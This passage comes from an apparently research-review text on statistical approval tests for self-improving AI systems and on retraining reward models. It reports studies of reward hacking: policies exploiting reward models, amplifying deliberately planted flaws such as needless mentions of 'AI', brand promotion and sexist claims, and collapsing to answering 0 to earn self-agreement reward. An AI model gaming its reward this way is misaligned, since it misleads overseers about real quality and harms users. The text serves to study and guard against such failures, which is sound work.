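Their theorem requires that, given everything that has happened so far, test k has at most an α_k probability of approving a change that brings no improvement. The developers must set α_k before they see that test's data, and the α_k must sum to at most δ. Adding up the error probabilities then shows that the chance of ever approving such a change is at most δ, even if the system designs each candidate in response to earlier results.

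A changing evaluator breaks the chain of guarantees across updates, but a corollary restores it when U stays the same. If the system changes only through approved updates, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every update raises U. This also prevents tolerated losses from adding up, because the test requires an improvement. However, developers can't use the test to approve a model that is equally good but cheaper to run.

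Smaller allowances require more evidence, but not much more. For scores between 0 and 1, a simple test detects a true gain μ with probability 1 − β if the number of examples exceeds

(2/μ²) [√log(1/α_k) + √log(1/β)]².

With δ = 5% and β = 10%, the fiftieth test needs about twice as many examples as the first, and the thousandth about 2.7 times as many. If the number of examples can't grow, the tests soon miss most improvements. In an example from Wu and colleagues, each observation is +1 or −1 and the true average gain is 0.10. With at most 512 observations, their test detects this gain 29% of the time at a constant 5% allowance, but only 4.6% of the time as the tenth test in a sequence. Even the best possible test would detect it only 14.6% of the time in that position.

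The experiments don't show much benefit from the error budget itself. In one, a program for computing integrals adjusted its own settings over 40 rounds. When it accepted changes after a quick check on eight tasks, 76.5% of the 2,000 runs included at least one change that brought no improvement. With the error budget, no run included such a change, and the final success rate was 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but the program needed about nine times as many evaluations. A constant 5% error allowance for each test also produced no mistakes, with fewer evaluations than the budget required.

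In further simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with a mistake from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were approvals of changes that had no effect, so preventing them saved almost no utility. The budget's stricter tests also missed real improvements. When the available gains were small, final utility was 0.03 with the budget and 0.12 with the constant allowance.

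The constant allowance did well partly because the runs were short. The test was also stricter than its nominal level, since a change with no effect passed only about 1% of the time.

Over 1,000 rounds at the same rates, about 63% of runs would include at least one mistake, so the case for a budget is stronger in long sequences.

Wu and colleagues also tested an image classifier that chose between learning rates. The first update passed the approval test, and accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second candidate looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain in the test, so the system rejected it. Two decisions are too few to show how the method performs over a long sequence.

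### Tests that stay valid however often developers look

An ordinary significance test is valid only if the developers fix the number of examples in advance. If they test at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches and stop at the first significant result, an update that brings no improvement passes more than 15% of the time. If they kept checking indefinitely, it would eventually pass.

Anytime-valid tests avoid this problem and are easiest to understand as betting games. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies one to agents that rewrite their own prompts. The old and new versions answer the same problems, and the test counts only those that exactly one version gets right. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half its current wealth on the new version at each counted problem. Wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if the new version was right and by 0.5 if the old one was. The agent adopts the change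 once wealth reaches 20.

If the new version is no better, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so average wealth never rises above 1. Suppose betting stops and the new version is approved as soon as wealth reaches 20. If this happened in more than one run in twenty, average wealth would exceed 1, which is impossible. The chance of a mistaken approval is therefore at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks the results.

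Eight wins in a row are enough for approval, while a candidate with one loss needs ten wins. Wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. A candidate that wins 60% is better than the old version but will usually fail, even with unlimited data. Smaller bets would detect this improvement more reliably but take longer to approve large gains.

ZayxShawn compared the betting test with the common rule of keeping any change that raises the score on a small test set. The agents used language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and the test set had 40 mathematics problems. In one experiment, the initial prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a real improvement. The common rule accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on separate problems. In all five runs, the betting test accepted only the real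 improvement.

In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random. The common rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, at least 72% of them useless or harmful, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The betting test accepted fewer than one change per run. But it can miss part of a smaller gain. When the harmful instruction was milder, the gain was 14 points with the betting test and 18 with the common rule.

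The 5% limit applies to each candidate rather than to the whole run, so errors add up over many candidates. Developers could fix this by raising the required wealth from 20 to 1/α_k. Reuse of the same 40 problems is harder to fix. The theorem requires the bets on a useless candidate to be fair, but they may not be if the agent designed the candidate after seeing results on those problems. A prompt that contained all 40 answers would win every disagreement and pass, although it would be no better on new problems. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover this reuse and relies on the experiments instead.

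Wu and colleagues reuse data in a way that keeps the test valid. They freeze each candidate, then draw 25,000 images at random, with replacement, from a pool of 49,968. Earlier use of the pool doesn't bias the new draw. But the result applies only to accuracy on that pool, so a model that had memorised the pool would correctly count as an improvement. Developers need images from outside the pool to draw conclusions about accuracy on new ones.

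### Certificates that still permit small losses

An error budget doesn't stop tolerances from adding up. DISCERN, an approval method from Balachandran's *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), illustrates this well because its error control is strong.

DISCERN relies on the fact that two models can differ in accuracy only on inputs where their predictions differ. If they disagree on less than 1% of inputs, the new model's accuracy can't be more than one percentage point lower. Developers can measure the disagreement rate by running both models on ordinary traffic, without labels. If the models disagree more often, people label a sample of the disagreements, and an anytime-valid test estimates the loss. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of labels grows with ρ²/ε², where ρ is the disagreement rate and ε is the tolerance. A method that ignores agreement needs about 1/ρ times as many, or 20 times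 as many if the models disagree on 5% of inputs.

Balachandran tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of models, including 70 pairs of fine-tuned language models. In the main experiment, the 95% confidence range excluded the true loss in one of 4,290 runs. DISCERN detected 651 of 660 cases in which the new model was at least two points worse, and raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities. It needed no labels for 56% of the harmless updates. For those with higher disagreement rates, it needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every input.

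DISCERN can also share one error budget across an unlimited sequence of updates. This rules out only mistaken verdicts, although Balachandran claims that it also rules out bio-creep. Suppose each of 50 updates breaks a different 0.9% of inputs that the system used to handle correctly. With a tolerance of one point, every update correctly passes without any labels, yet accuracy falls by 45 points in total.

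The main guarantee also excludes preference-based and judge-based losses, including the objectives used in RLHF. It requires the loss to depend only on the prediction and the correct label, so that two models making the same prediction have the same loss. An extension covers reward losses that change smoothly with a model's numerical output, but not open-ended text scored by a judge. Even if the theory applied, it would save little for chat assistants, because two versions rarely write identical answers and so would disagree on almost every prompt.

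An average can also hide a loss for one group of users. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, divide the test data into slices, such as languages or customer groups. Their method keeps the old model unless there is good evidence that no slice loses more than its tolerance under the update.

Requiring evidence of safety before releasing an update differs from releasing it unless there is good evidence of harm. In a simulation with 32 slices of 512 examples each, one slice lost 2.2 points against a tolerance of 2. The first rule released the update in 2.6% of trials, and the second released it in 99.7%. That loss exceeded the tolerance by only 0.2 points, which would be hard for any test to detect, but the rules also differ for larger losses. If the true loss is 20 points, the tolerance is 5 and the measurement has a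 standard error of 10, the first rule releases the update 0.08% of the time and the second releases it 56% of the time.

The 5% limit has to be corrected for the number of candidates tested. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates on a simulated test set, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the limit by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. The limit doesn't need a correction for the number of slices, because a harmful update can be approved only if it passes on the slice it harms.

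On real data, their test never approved an update. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with about 36 test examples per digit and a tolerance of three points. With so few examples, a candidate had to score about 38 points higher than the old model on every digit to pass. The old model was already about 95% accurate, so even a perfect candidate would have failed. A candidate with exactly the same measured accuracy as the old model would have needed about 6,700 examples per digit to pass.

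Zhang and colleagues note that tolerances accumulate over repeated releases and mention two remedies, which they don't test. One is a cumulative tolerance budget. This requires many more test examples than an error budget does, because the number needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance. If a total of five points is divided equally among 20 releases, each test has a tolerance of a quarter of a point and needs 400 times as many examples as a test with a tolerance of five points. If the developers don't know how many releases there will be and shrink the tolerance by the same formula as the error allowance, the tenth test needs about 3,000 times as many examples as the first.

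The other remedy, comparing every release with a fixed reference, avoids this problem because the tolerance never has to shrink. In the example with 50 updates, though, the second update would disagree with the original model on 1.8% of inputs, so DISCERN could not approve it without labels.

### Whether a system can accept improvements forever

If the error allowance keeps shrinking, the tests may eventually stop approving anything. Scrivens (2026) proves a result of this kind in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*. Let α_n be the chance that test n approves a harmful change and t_n the chance that it approves a safe one. Scrivens wants the sum of all α_n to be finite, which limits the total risk, and the sum of all t_n to be infinite, so that the system never stops accepting safe changes.

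The theorem states that no test that classifies changes as safe or harmful can meet both conditions if α_n falls at least as fast as c/n^p, with p above 1. The error budget above is such a case, with p = 2. The proof starts from the inequality

t_n ≤ C α_n^β,

where β is below one. The constants C and β depend on how much safe and harmful changes resemble each other in the test. If they overlap enough, β can be close enough to one that the right-hand side has a finite sum, and then the sum of t_n is finite too.

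For example, suppose each change's test score follows a bell curve, and safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average than harmful ones. If the α_n may sum to at most 1 over a million tests, the best test approves only about 87 of a million safe changes. With the shrinking allowance and δ = 5%, it would approve about 0.6 changes on average over an infinite sequence of safe ones.

The result assumes that safe and harmful changes remain equally hard to tell apart in every test. Scrivens extends the theorem to changing conditions, but only if the changes can't become more distinguishable than some fixed limit. Developers who can collect more evidence for each test aren't bound by such a limit. If the score is an average over independent examples, using 23 times as many examples widens the gap between safe and harmful changes from 1 to about 4.8 standard deviations. The same risk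 budget then permits about 500,000 approvals instead of 87. To keep approving half of all safe changes indefinitely, developers only have to increase the number of examples per test with the logarithm of the number of tests.

Wu and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion. If no test uses more than N observations of +1 or −1, the expected total number of approvals is at most 2^N δ. For N = 512, this bound is far too large to predict when a real system would stop improving, and there is no bound if N can grow.

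More test inputs won't help distinguish a harmful change from a safe one if both behave identically on all inputs of that kind. Scrivens also acknowledges that the theorem fails for some allowances that shrink more slowly, such as those proportional to 1/(n log² n). The conclusion that safety will mathematically require formal verification is therefore too strong.

The verification method that Scrivens proposes accepts any change that keeps the model's parameters within a certain distance of a version known to be safe, a distance small enough to guarantee that no accepted change is harmful. In a test on GPT-2, all 50 changes within that distance met the safety criterion, though the distance relied on an estimated constant. The method can accept such changes indefinitely, but they all stay close to the same starting version, so the total improvement may be small. To go further, developers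 would have to verify a new starting version. For a model with the dimensions of a 7-billion-parameter system, the proven bound allows about two training steps.

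## Experiments with labels from outside the loop

Approval tests can stop bad updates, but researchers have to run a retraining loop to find out how often it produces them. Wolf and colleagues ran one for four rounds in a simulation where a fixed gold reward model supplied every label.

### Four rounds with a simulated rater

The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters that could already follow instructions. In each round it wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better one. A new reward model with 70 million parameters (160 million in some runs) learned from these choices, and the policy trained against it for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, Wolf and colleagues scored the policy's answers to 2,000 other instructions with both the reward model and the gold model. They ran nearly every version with eight random seeds.

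The KL penalty was very weak. With β = 0.0001, a policy at a KL divergence of 200 lost only 0.02 points, so the penalty did little to prevent overoptimisation within a round. The experiment was therefore a demanding test of whether the next round could repair the damage.

Wolf and colleagues varied three decisions:

| Decision | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | Only the latest, an equal sample from every round, or all of them | Training on all of them gave the highest gold scores |
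| Which reward model to use | The latest, the mean score of all, the lowest score of all, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models; with larger ones, the mean and the lowest score came close to pooling all comparisons |
| Where the policy starts | The original policy, the latest policy, or a point between the last round's start and end | Starting from the original policy was the most reliable |

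When every round restarted from the original policy and pooled all the comparisons, the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed with each round. Gold scores also rose, mostly in the first three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every version.

By the fourth round, pooling had given the reward model 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, most of them from newer policies, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of newer data. Wolf and colleagues didn't try collecting 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers at the start. However, the versions that used only the latest comparisons or an equal sample did much better in round four than in round one with no more training data, so newer answers helped even without more labels.

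Average scores can agree while the highest ones differ, and training pushes the policy towards the highest. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the two models' whole distributions of scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. In every round, the distributions grew more alike at first, then moved apart as the policy went beyond the answers in the training data. This measure doesn't match scores answer by answer, so if the gold scores are spread symmetrically around their mean, a reward model that ranks every answer backwards has the same distribution.

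### Restarting the policy or continuing from the last one

Policies trained against the fourth reward model ended with higher gold scores than policies trained from the same starting point against the first. This is evidence against the idea that errors always compound in a retraining loop, since compounding errors would have made the fourth reward model a worse guide than the first.

But restarting the policy removes one of the two ways errors can carry over. A bad policy could then affect the next round only through the answers it contributed, and the gold model labelled those correctly. When each round continued from the latest policy, the damage could also persist in the policy itself. That version overoptimised in the first two rounds and didn't recover in the last two, while the version that restarted the policy but sampled its comparisons in the same way improved every round.

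Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning compares these outputs and makes the better ones more likely, so a policy that keeps writing nearly the same answer has little to learn from, even with a good reward model. New labels probably also become less informative, because the rater has to choose between two similar answers.

This is the clearest experimental case of damage that persists despite outside labels, but it only partly fits the definition of compounding drift. Training maximised the score from each round's reward model, so each update presumably raised that score and would have passed a check based on it. It is less clear that the loss would have kept growing, because four rounds are too few to distinguish a steady decline from one that levels off. The damage was also partly avoidable, since every round ran for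 all 6,000 steps even if the gold score was already falling. Wolf and colleagues recommend stopping earlier.

The compromise between restarting and continuing was to average the weights of the policies from the start and end of the last round. Its results improved steadily on average, but it didn't recover the runs that had overoptimised most. It did much better with the larger reward models, and Wolf and colleagues suspect it might eventually overtake restarting, which makes the policy relearn everything in each round. Larger reward models and keeping old data, the two changes that helped here, also largely prevented the collapse in the simulation that Gauthier and colleagues used to test foresighted policy optimisation.

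The simulation leaves out much of what could go wrong with human raters, such as fatigue and changing standards. The policy also can't fool the gold model, because the gold model's score defines quality. The models were tiny by current standards, and four rounds are too few to rule out slow drift. A loss of half a percent per round would add up to only 2%, which would be hard to detect among much larger gains.

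### When good answers share a flaw

Accurate labels don't always correct a flaw, because a comparison records which answer won but not why. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to exploit this. When a prompt contained "can you", about half the policy's answers were good but mentioned "AI" needlessly, and the rest were poor and didn't mention it.

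GPT-4.1, a fixed outside model, ranked the answers. When two answers had similar content, it ranked the one without the keyword "AI" higher 79% of the time. But most of the policy's good answers contained the keyword. In 41% of the first round's pairs only the winner mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the loser did. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%. The reward model learned to favour the keyword, and training raised the share of answers containing it from 19% to nearly 100%.

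Hahm and colleagues then ran five rounds with the most robust design from Wolf and colleagues' experiments, which pools all the comparisons and restarts from the original policy. The keyword spread as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth, and retraining largely suppressed it only in the fifth.

The error was corrected because later rounds diluted the misleading pairs. Each round added 2,560 comparisons of answers from the best policy so far, and nearly all of those answers mentioned "AI", so the new pairs provided no further evidence in favour of the keyword. If none of them contained a misleading contrast, the share of pairs in which only the winner had the keyword would have fallen from 41% to about 14% by the fifth round. This helped because the contrasting pairs had caused the error. In the earlier praise example, the loss of contrasting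 pairs prevented a correction because those pairs would have exposed the error.

In the fifth round, quality also improved more slowly. The original policy could hardly write a good answer without the keyword, so avoiding the keyword meant giving up some quality. A better evaluator doesn't solve this problem. When Hahm and colleagues used four independent reward models that penalized the keyword to pick the best of several answers, the keyword still became more common as the number of candidates grew. Developers would have to teach the policy to write good answers without the keyword, for example with demonstrations.

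GPT-4.1 judged that the policy had improved, so this result is a loss of true utility only if people mind the flaw. An unnecessary mention of "AI" is fairly harmless, but the same method amplified brand promotion and sexist claims when a reward model picked the best of several answers. Hahm and colleagues planted all these flaws deliberately and leave open how often such flaws arise in ordinary training.

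### Repairing a reward model after an exploit

Another experiment tested whether developers can fix a reward model by training it on examples of the tricks that fooled it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply to counselling patients, using a reward model that had learned from clinical psychologists' judgements. Over 200 steps, the reward rose steadily, but the policy's score on an outside counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

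Baldo and colleagues listed 20 such habits and built about 15,000 new comparisons in which the winning reply had none of them and the losing reply had at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so, retrained the reward model and trained a new policy against it. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the new policy's bad habits were different from the old ones. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was 78.5% before the repair and 78.6% after, so developers could not have detected the problem with this standard test.

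The result suggests that fixing known exploits one by one may leave many others, but it is weak evidence against retraining on outside labels. An AI judge decided which replies had the bad habits, and every winning reply also had to rank in the top quarter of the old reward model's scores. The new data therefore repeated any of the old model's errors that weren't on the list. By contrast, the gold labels in Wolf and colleagues' simulation could correct any error that appeared in the answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, warns that a policy and evaluator that adapt to each other without such outside grounding can settle on shared shortcuts.

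Baldo and colleagues had more success with corrections during training. Every five steps, a separate language model examined 32 recent replies and could add one penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to encourage. With these penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. This method can only react to habits that have already appeared, but it does so within a few steps instead of waiting for the next round.

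### Reusing old labels for a new policy

New human labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones. In statistical terms, the usual reward model is inconsistent, because even unlimited data from the original policy wouldn't give the best fit for a later policy.

Importance weighting corrects this by making each old comparison count as often as it would occur under the current policy. A comparison between answers A and B gets the weight

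w = [π_k(A)/π_0(A)] × [π_k(B)/π_0(B)].

The raters' verdict on two answers doesn't depend on which policy wrote them, so the old label is still valid. In the earlier praise example, one update made answers with praise 4.5 times as likely and answers without it 0.61 times as likely. A pair with one answer of each kind therefore gets a weight of 4.5 × 0.61, or about 2.75. Such pairs made up 18% of the original data, and the weights raise their share to about half, the same share as if the raters had compared π_1's answers.

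A few comparisons can receive very large weights, a problem shared with the weighted returns used to test a new policy on logged data. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, so if that weight is 100 times as large, the same guarantee requires about 10,000 times as many labels.

A small demonstration with two-dimensional actions used the full weights. Ordinary training stalled, while retraining with importance weights brought the policy close to the optimum in three stages. The language model experiments flattened the weights by capping each one at 10 and then raising it to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is then 1.002, and a pair that the current policy is a million times less likely to write still has a weight of 0.986. The reward model therefore trains on almost the same data as before.

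The complete method nevertheless did well. A gold reward model labelled about 278,000 pairs once, at the start, and later compared the trained policies' answers with reference answers. These are some of the win rates:

| Task and policy | Ordinary training | Pseudo-labels | Reweighted old labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1 billion parameters | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, 1.5 billion parameters | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
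| Chat, 1 billion parameters | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Chat, 1.5 billion parameters | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

The pseudo-label method, which has the loop produce its own labels for new answers, did worse than ordinary training in three of the four comparisons.

Most of the method's advantage probably comes from a change to the KL penalty rather than from the weights. After each stage, Ackermann and colleagues reset the penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a test with one random seed, ordinary training reached a win rate of 59.6%. Resetting the penalty raised this to 67.5% with the original reward model, and the full method reached 71.7%. The remaining 4.2 points are no more than the variation between different degrees of flattening, which gave win rates from 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear trend. The tests also didn't include a reward model retrained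 on the same data with equal weights, so even a real gain might come from retraining alone.

The experiment is still useful for judging the danger of continuing from the latest policy. Ackermann and colleagues did this, and in a longer run the win rate kept rising, to 74.4% after four stages and 74.9% after five. Their KL penalty was at least 500 times as strong as in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, and their first reward model had far more data. The failure in that earlier experiment therefore probably came from continuing with a policy that had already overoptimised, rather than from continuing itself.

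Importance weighting needs old comparisons that resemble the new answers. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) instead use unlabelled examples of the new answers to train the reward model so that its internal representations of the old and new answers are hard to tell apart. This often helped when the raters' standards carried over, for example from English questions to translated ones.

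Under the paper's theorem, the error on new answers can exceed the error on old ones by at most a multiple of the distance between the two sets. As stated, the theorem fails when the better answer changes. In the earlier example, the ideal length is 200 words, and an answer of y hundred words has a true utility of 4y − y². An answer of 290 words is therefore slightly better than one of 100 words, but one of 310 words is slightly worse. Suppose a reward model gives two points per hundred words. By the paper's measure, its error is 2% on pairs of 100 and 290 words and 98.5% on pairs of 100 and 310 words, while the theorem's limit for the second error is only about 12%. Without labels, there is no way to tell from the new answers that the raters' verdict has reversed.

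### A frozen judge that kept track of the truth

Retraining an evaluator is worthwhile only if a frozen one would have failed, and some last longer than others. *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, from the company FuturixAI, uses a judge with 26 billion parameters. The judge estimates the probability that a mathematics solution has the right final answer, without seeing the answer key. The developers averaged its estimates over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then adjusted the result with two parameters fitted to 1,024 labelled solutions. They then froze the judge and trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters against it for 100 steps.

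The policy's accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% from training with the answer key. Training with random rewards produced only 72.8%, so the judge's scores were responsible for most of the gain. Throughout training, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true share of correct answers. Because this error was nearly constant, it mostly cancels out in a comparison of two versions of the policy. The error could have hidden a drop in accuracy of at most about two points, however many updates separated the two versions.

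The judge was less reliable on harder problems. The developers trained another policy for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that the original policy mostly failed, with partial credit for promising attempts. The judge gave the new policy's answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. Test accuracy still rose to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training with the answer key. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9% to 10%, so the policy didn't seem to be learning to exploit the judge's overconfidence.

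Baldo and colleagues' frozen reward model failed in a longer test, in which the policy produced about 102,000 replies during training, four times as many as the mathematics policy in the main run. Judging a counselling reply is also less clear-cut than judging a final answer, and the mathematics judge was about 15 times as large as the policy it scored. Any of these differences could explain why only the counselling reward model failed. The mathematics result also comes from one training run per reward, so it is too early to credit calibration for the difference.

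## Experiments in which models judge their own outputs

When models label their own outputs, developers save the cost of human ratings but lose the signal that corrected the reward model in the experiments with outside labels. Any improvement has to come from information already in the models.

### Self-rewarding language models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model as both policy and evaluator. They first fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times, from 0 to 5, against a list of criteria. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed a training pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preferences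 without a separate reward model.

The paper counts three iterations, but the first is the initial fine-tuning, so the model trained on its own grades only twice.

| | Fine-tuned model | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answer length, relative to the start | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
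| Science questions | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Mathematics word problems | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Factual questions | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgements. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers tend to get better ratings, so length may explain part of the gain. In a blind test on 50 prompts, the researchers' own judgements agreed in direction with GPT-4's.

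Yuan and colleagues describe the results on standard tests as roughly stable, but scores in the last three rows fell in both rounds, as did scores on a test of common sense. Scores on a fifth test, of general knowledge, stayed level. No fall exceeded three points, so an approval test that allowed drops of that size would have passed each update. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training prompts had little to do with these tasks. Two rounds are too few to tell whether the decline would have continued.

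The model did get better at judging, but most of the improvement came from the human-based grading examples, which raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two rounds of self-rewarding then added three points. This test used answers written by people rather than the policy's own latest ones.

The loop also used a different model, Claude 2, to compare successive checkpoints and decide when to stop training. Yuan and colleagues didn't evaluate safety or investigate whether the policy could learn to exploit its own grading, and they call their results preliminary.

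Such a loop can also stall. DPO learns from the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer, and *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) finds that the model's internal representations of the two grow more alike over the rounds. The training signal disappears as this difference does. The paper proposes taking rejected answers from the initial model and using a later model to help select the chosen ones.

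### Labelling the newer answer as the better one

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, retrain a separate reward model without new human labels. After each policy update, the old and new policies answer the same prompts. The researchers treat the new policy's answer as the better one because they assume the update improved the policy.

One round consists of a policy update, a reward model update and another policy update, each on a third of about 60,000 prompts. Both models had 8 billion parameters. The policy's win rate on a length-corrected chat benchmark rose from 23.1% to 38.4% and then 54.1%. A policy trained three times against the frozen reward model, using all the prompts, reached 47.2%. In a second round, Shi and colleagues restarted both models from their original versions and used the trained ones only to generate better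 training data, and both models improved further.

The reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 84.7% to 87.0% in the first round. The whole gain came from the reasoning category, which rose by 9.3 points, while changes in the other three categories cancelled each other out. The policy's score on mathematics word problems fell from 75.2% to 70.7%, though it fell slightly more with the frozen reward model.

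Shi and colleagues also used the retrained reward model to train a policy from another developer. Its win rate was 46.8%, compared with 42.0% when trained with the original reward model. This is some evidence against the worry about shared shortcuts raised in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

Several ablations removed one part of the method at a time. In the full method, the reward model trained on a mixture of the new comparisons and older pairs labelled by the original reward model. Without the new comparisons, the policy's score on the chat benchmark fell by 6.3 points, although the reward model's own benchmark score barely changed. Without the older pairs, the policy's score fell less, but the reward model's score fell slightly. Two filters that relied more on the old reward model's judgments produced slightly better reward model scores but worse policies. A reward model's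 benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how well it will train a policy.

The gains are surprising, because in an idealised loop these labels contain no new information. Suppose that the policy update is the exact exponential tilt, so π_1 is proportional to π_0 e^(V_1/β). If one of the answers A and B comes from each policy, the odds that A is the newer one are

[π_1(A) π_0(B)] / [π_0(A) π_1(B)] = e^([V_1(A) − V_1(B)]/β).

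A reward model trained to prefer the newer answer therefore learns V_2 = V_1/β, plus a constant. It ranks answers in the same order as V_1, but if β is below one, it increases the differences between their scores. In the earlier praise example, with β = 0.5, the undeserved point for praise becomes two. The share of answers with praise then rises from 45% to 98% in the next round, compared with 86% under the old reward model.

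The measured gains must come from differences between real training and this ideal. A capable language model may generalise from its training pairs better than the reward model that labelled them, and the new comparisons could pass some of that ability back to the reward model. This would fit the large gain in reasoning, where Shi and colleagues say the policy was already strong.

Their convergence theorem assumes that the automatic labels are unbiased, and it shows only that the scores of ideal answers never fall from one round to the next. Each round's scores come from a different reward model, so a reward model that added one point to every score would count as an improvement.

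Another experiment shows what happens when the newer policy is worse. Shi and colleagues split the policy's training prompts into four smaller updates:

| Update | Share of prompts on which the reward model prefers the new policy | Win rate on the chat benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

In the fourth update, the reward model still preferred the new policy, but the policy's score on the outside benchmark fell by 4.6 points. A test requiring only that the reward model rate the new policy no worse than the last would have approved it. The next reward model would then have trained on pairs that labeled the worse policy's answers as better. The method's data filter would have caught few of these mistakes, because it removes only pairs in which the current reward model clearly prefers the older answer.

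Shi and colleagues avoided this by stopping when the new policy won on fewer than 60% of prompts. This worked here, but a single run can't show that 60% is the right threshold for other models. The reward model's preference was also stronger in the third update than in the first, so it gave little warning before the decline.

### Voting on the right answer

Mathematics problems allow a simpler kind of self-labelling. The policy answers a question several times, the most common final answer becomes the label, and every attempt that reaches this answer earns a reward. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse this method. If p is the share of attempts that give the majority answer, an ideal update changes it to

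p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Suppose that 40% of attempts give one wrong answer, 35% give the right answer and the rest are scattered among other answers. With β = 1, the wrong answer's share grows to 64%, 83% and then 93% over three updates, while the right answer's share falls to 4%. If the right answer had started with 40%, its share would have grown by the same amounts. He and colleagues prove that the initial majority answer's share approaches 100% if the majority never changes and every update increases its share.

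Their experiments on single questions are consistent with this. In 22 of 25 runs, training only made the policy more certain of the answer it already preferred. In the other three, it changed whether the policy's main answer was correct. These runs rewarded the policy's confidence in its own text instead of using votes, but this had a similar effect.

With thousands of questions, the results were worse than the theorem suggests. Training on votes at first matched or beat training with an answer key, but accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising. He et al. varied four settings across five self-rewarding methods and found that nearly all combinations eventually got worse. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps.

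In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) saw the same collapse in three self-rewarding methods on two mathematics datasets of 7,500 and about 14,100 questions. One policy, trained by voting, correctly worked out that an answer was 142 but gave 0 as its final answer. A policy that answers every question with 0 always agrees with itself, so it earns the full reward. Another method rewarded confident predictions, and its policy learned to repeat text until it reached the length limit.

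In one run that Zhang and colleagues report, the share of correct labels rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. Sharpening each question's first majority answer can't explain this, because the share would then have stayed constant. The majority answers must have changed, presumably because the policy learned a shortcut that worked on every question.

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. One pairs each question with a rephrased version and uses the majority answer to one version as the label for the other. This method remained stable on the smaller dataset but collapsed on the larger one. The labels still come from the current policy, and a policy that answers 0 to every question will also answer 0 to a rephrased one.

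The other remedy uses a teacher, a second copy of the model that votes on the labels. Its weights are a running average of the policy's. Each step moves the teacher about 1% of the way towards the current policy early in training and about 0.01% near the end. If the policy starts to answer 0, the teacher still gives its usual answers, so the policy loses reward. This version stayed stable on both datasets.

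These are some results for a model with 4 billion parameters trained on the larger dataset:

| Source of labels | Word problems | Harder problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.2% | 71.2% | 4.6% |
| Majority vote | 64.1% | 73.4% | 9.2% |
| Vote on rephrased questions | 75.9% | 73.8% | 10.6% |
| Vote by the slow teacher | 91.9% | 77.8% | 14.3% |
| Answer key | 85.1% | 83.6% | 20.6% |

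The teacher's labels worked better than the answer key's on word problems, perhaps because the model already had most of the ability it needed. The answer key was clearly better on the harder tests.

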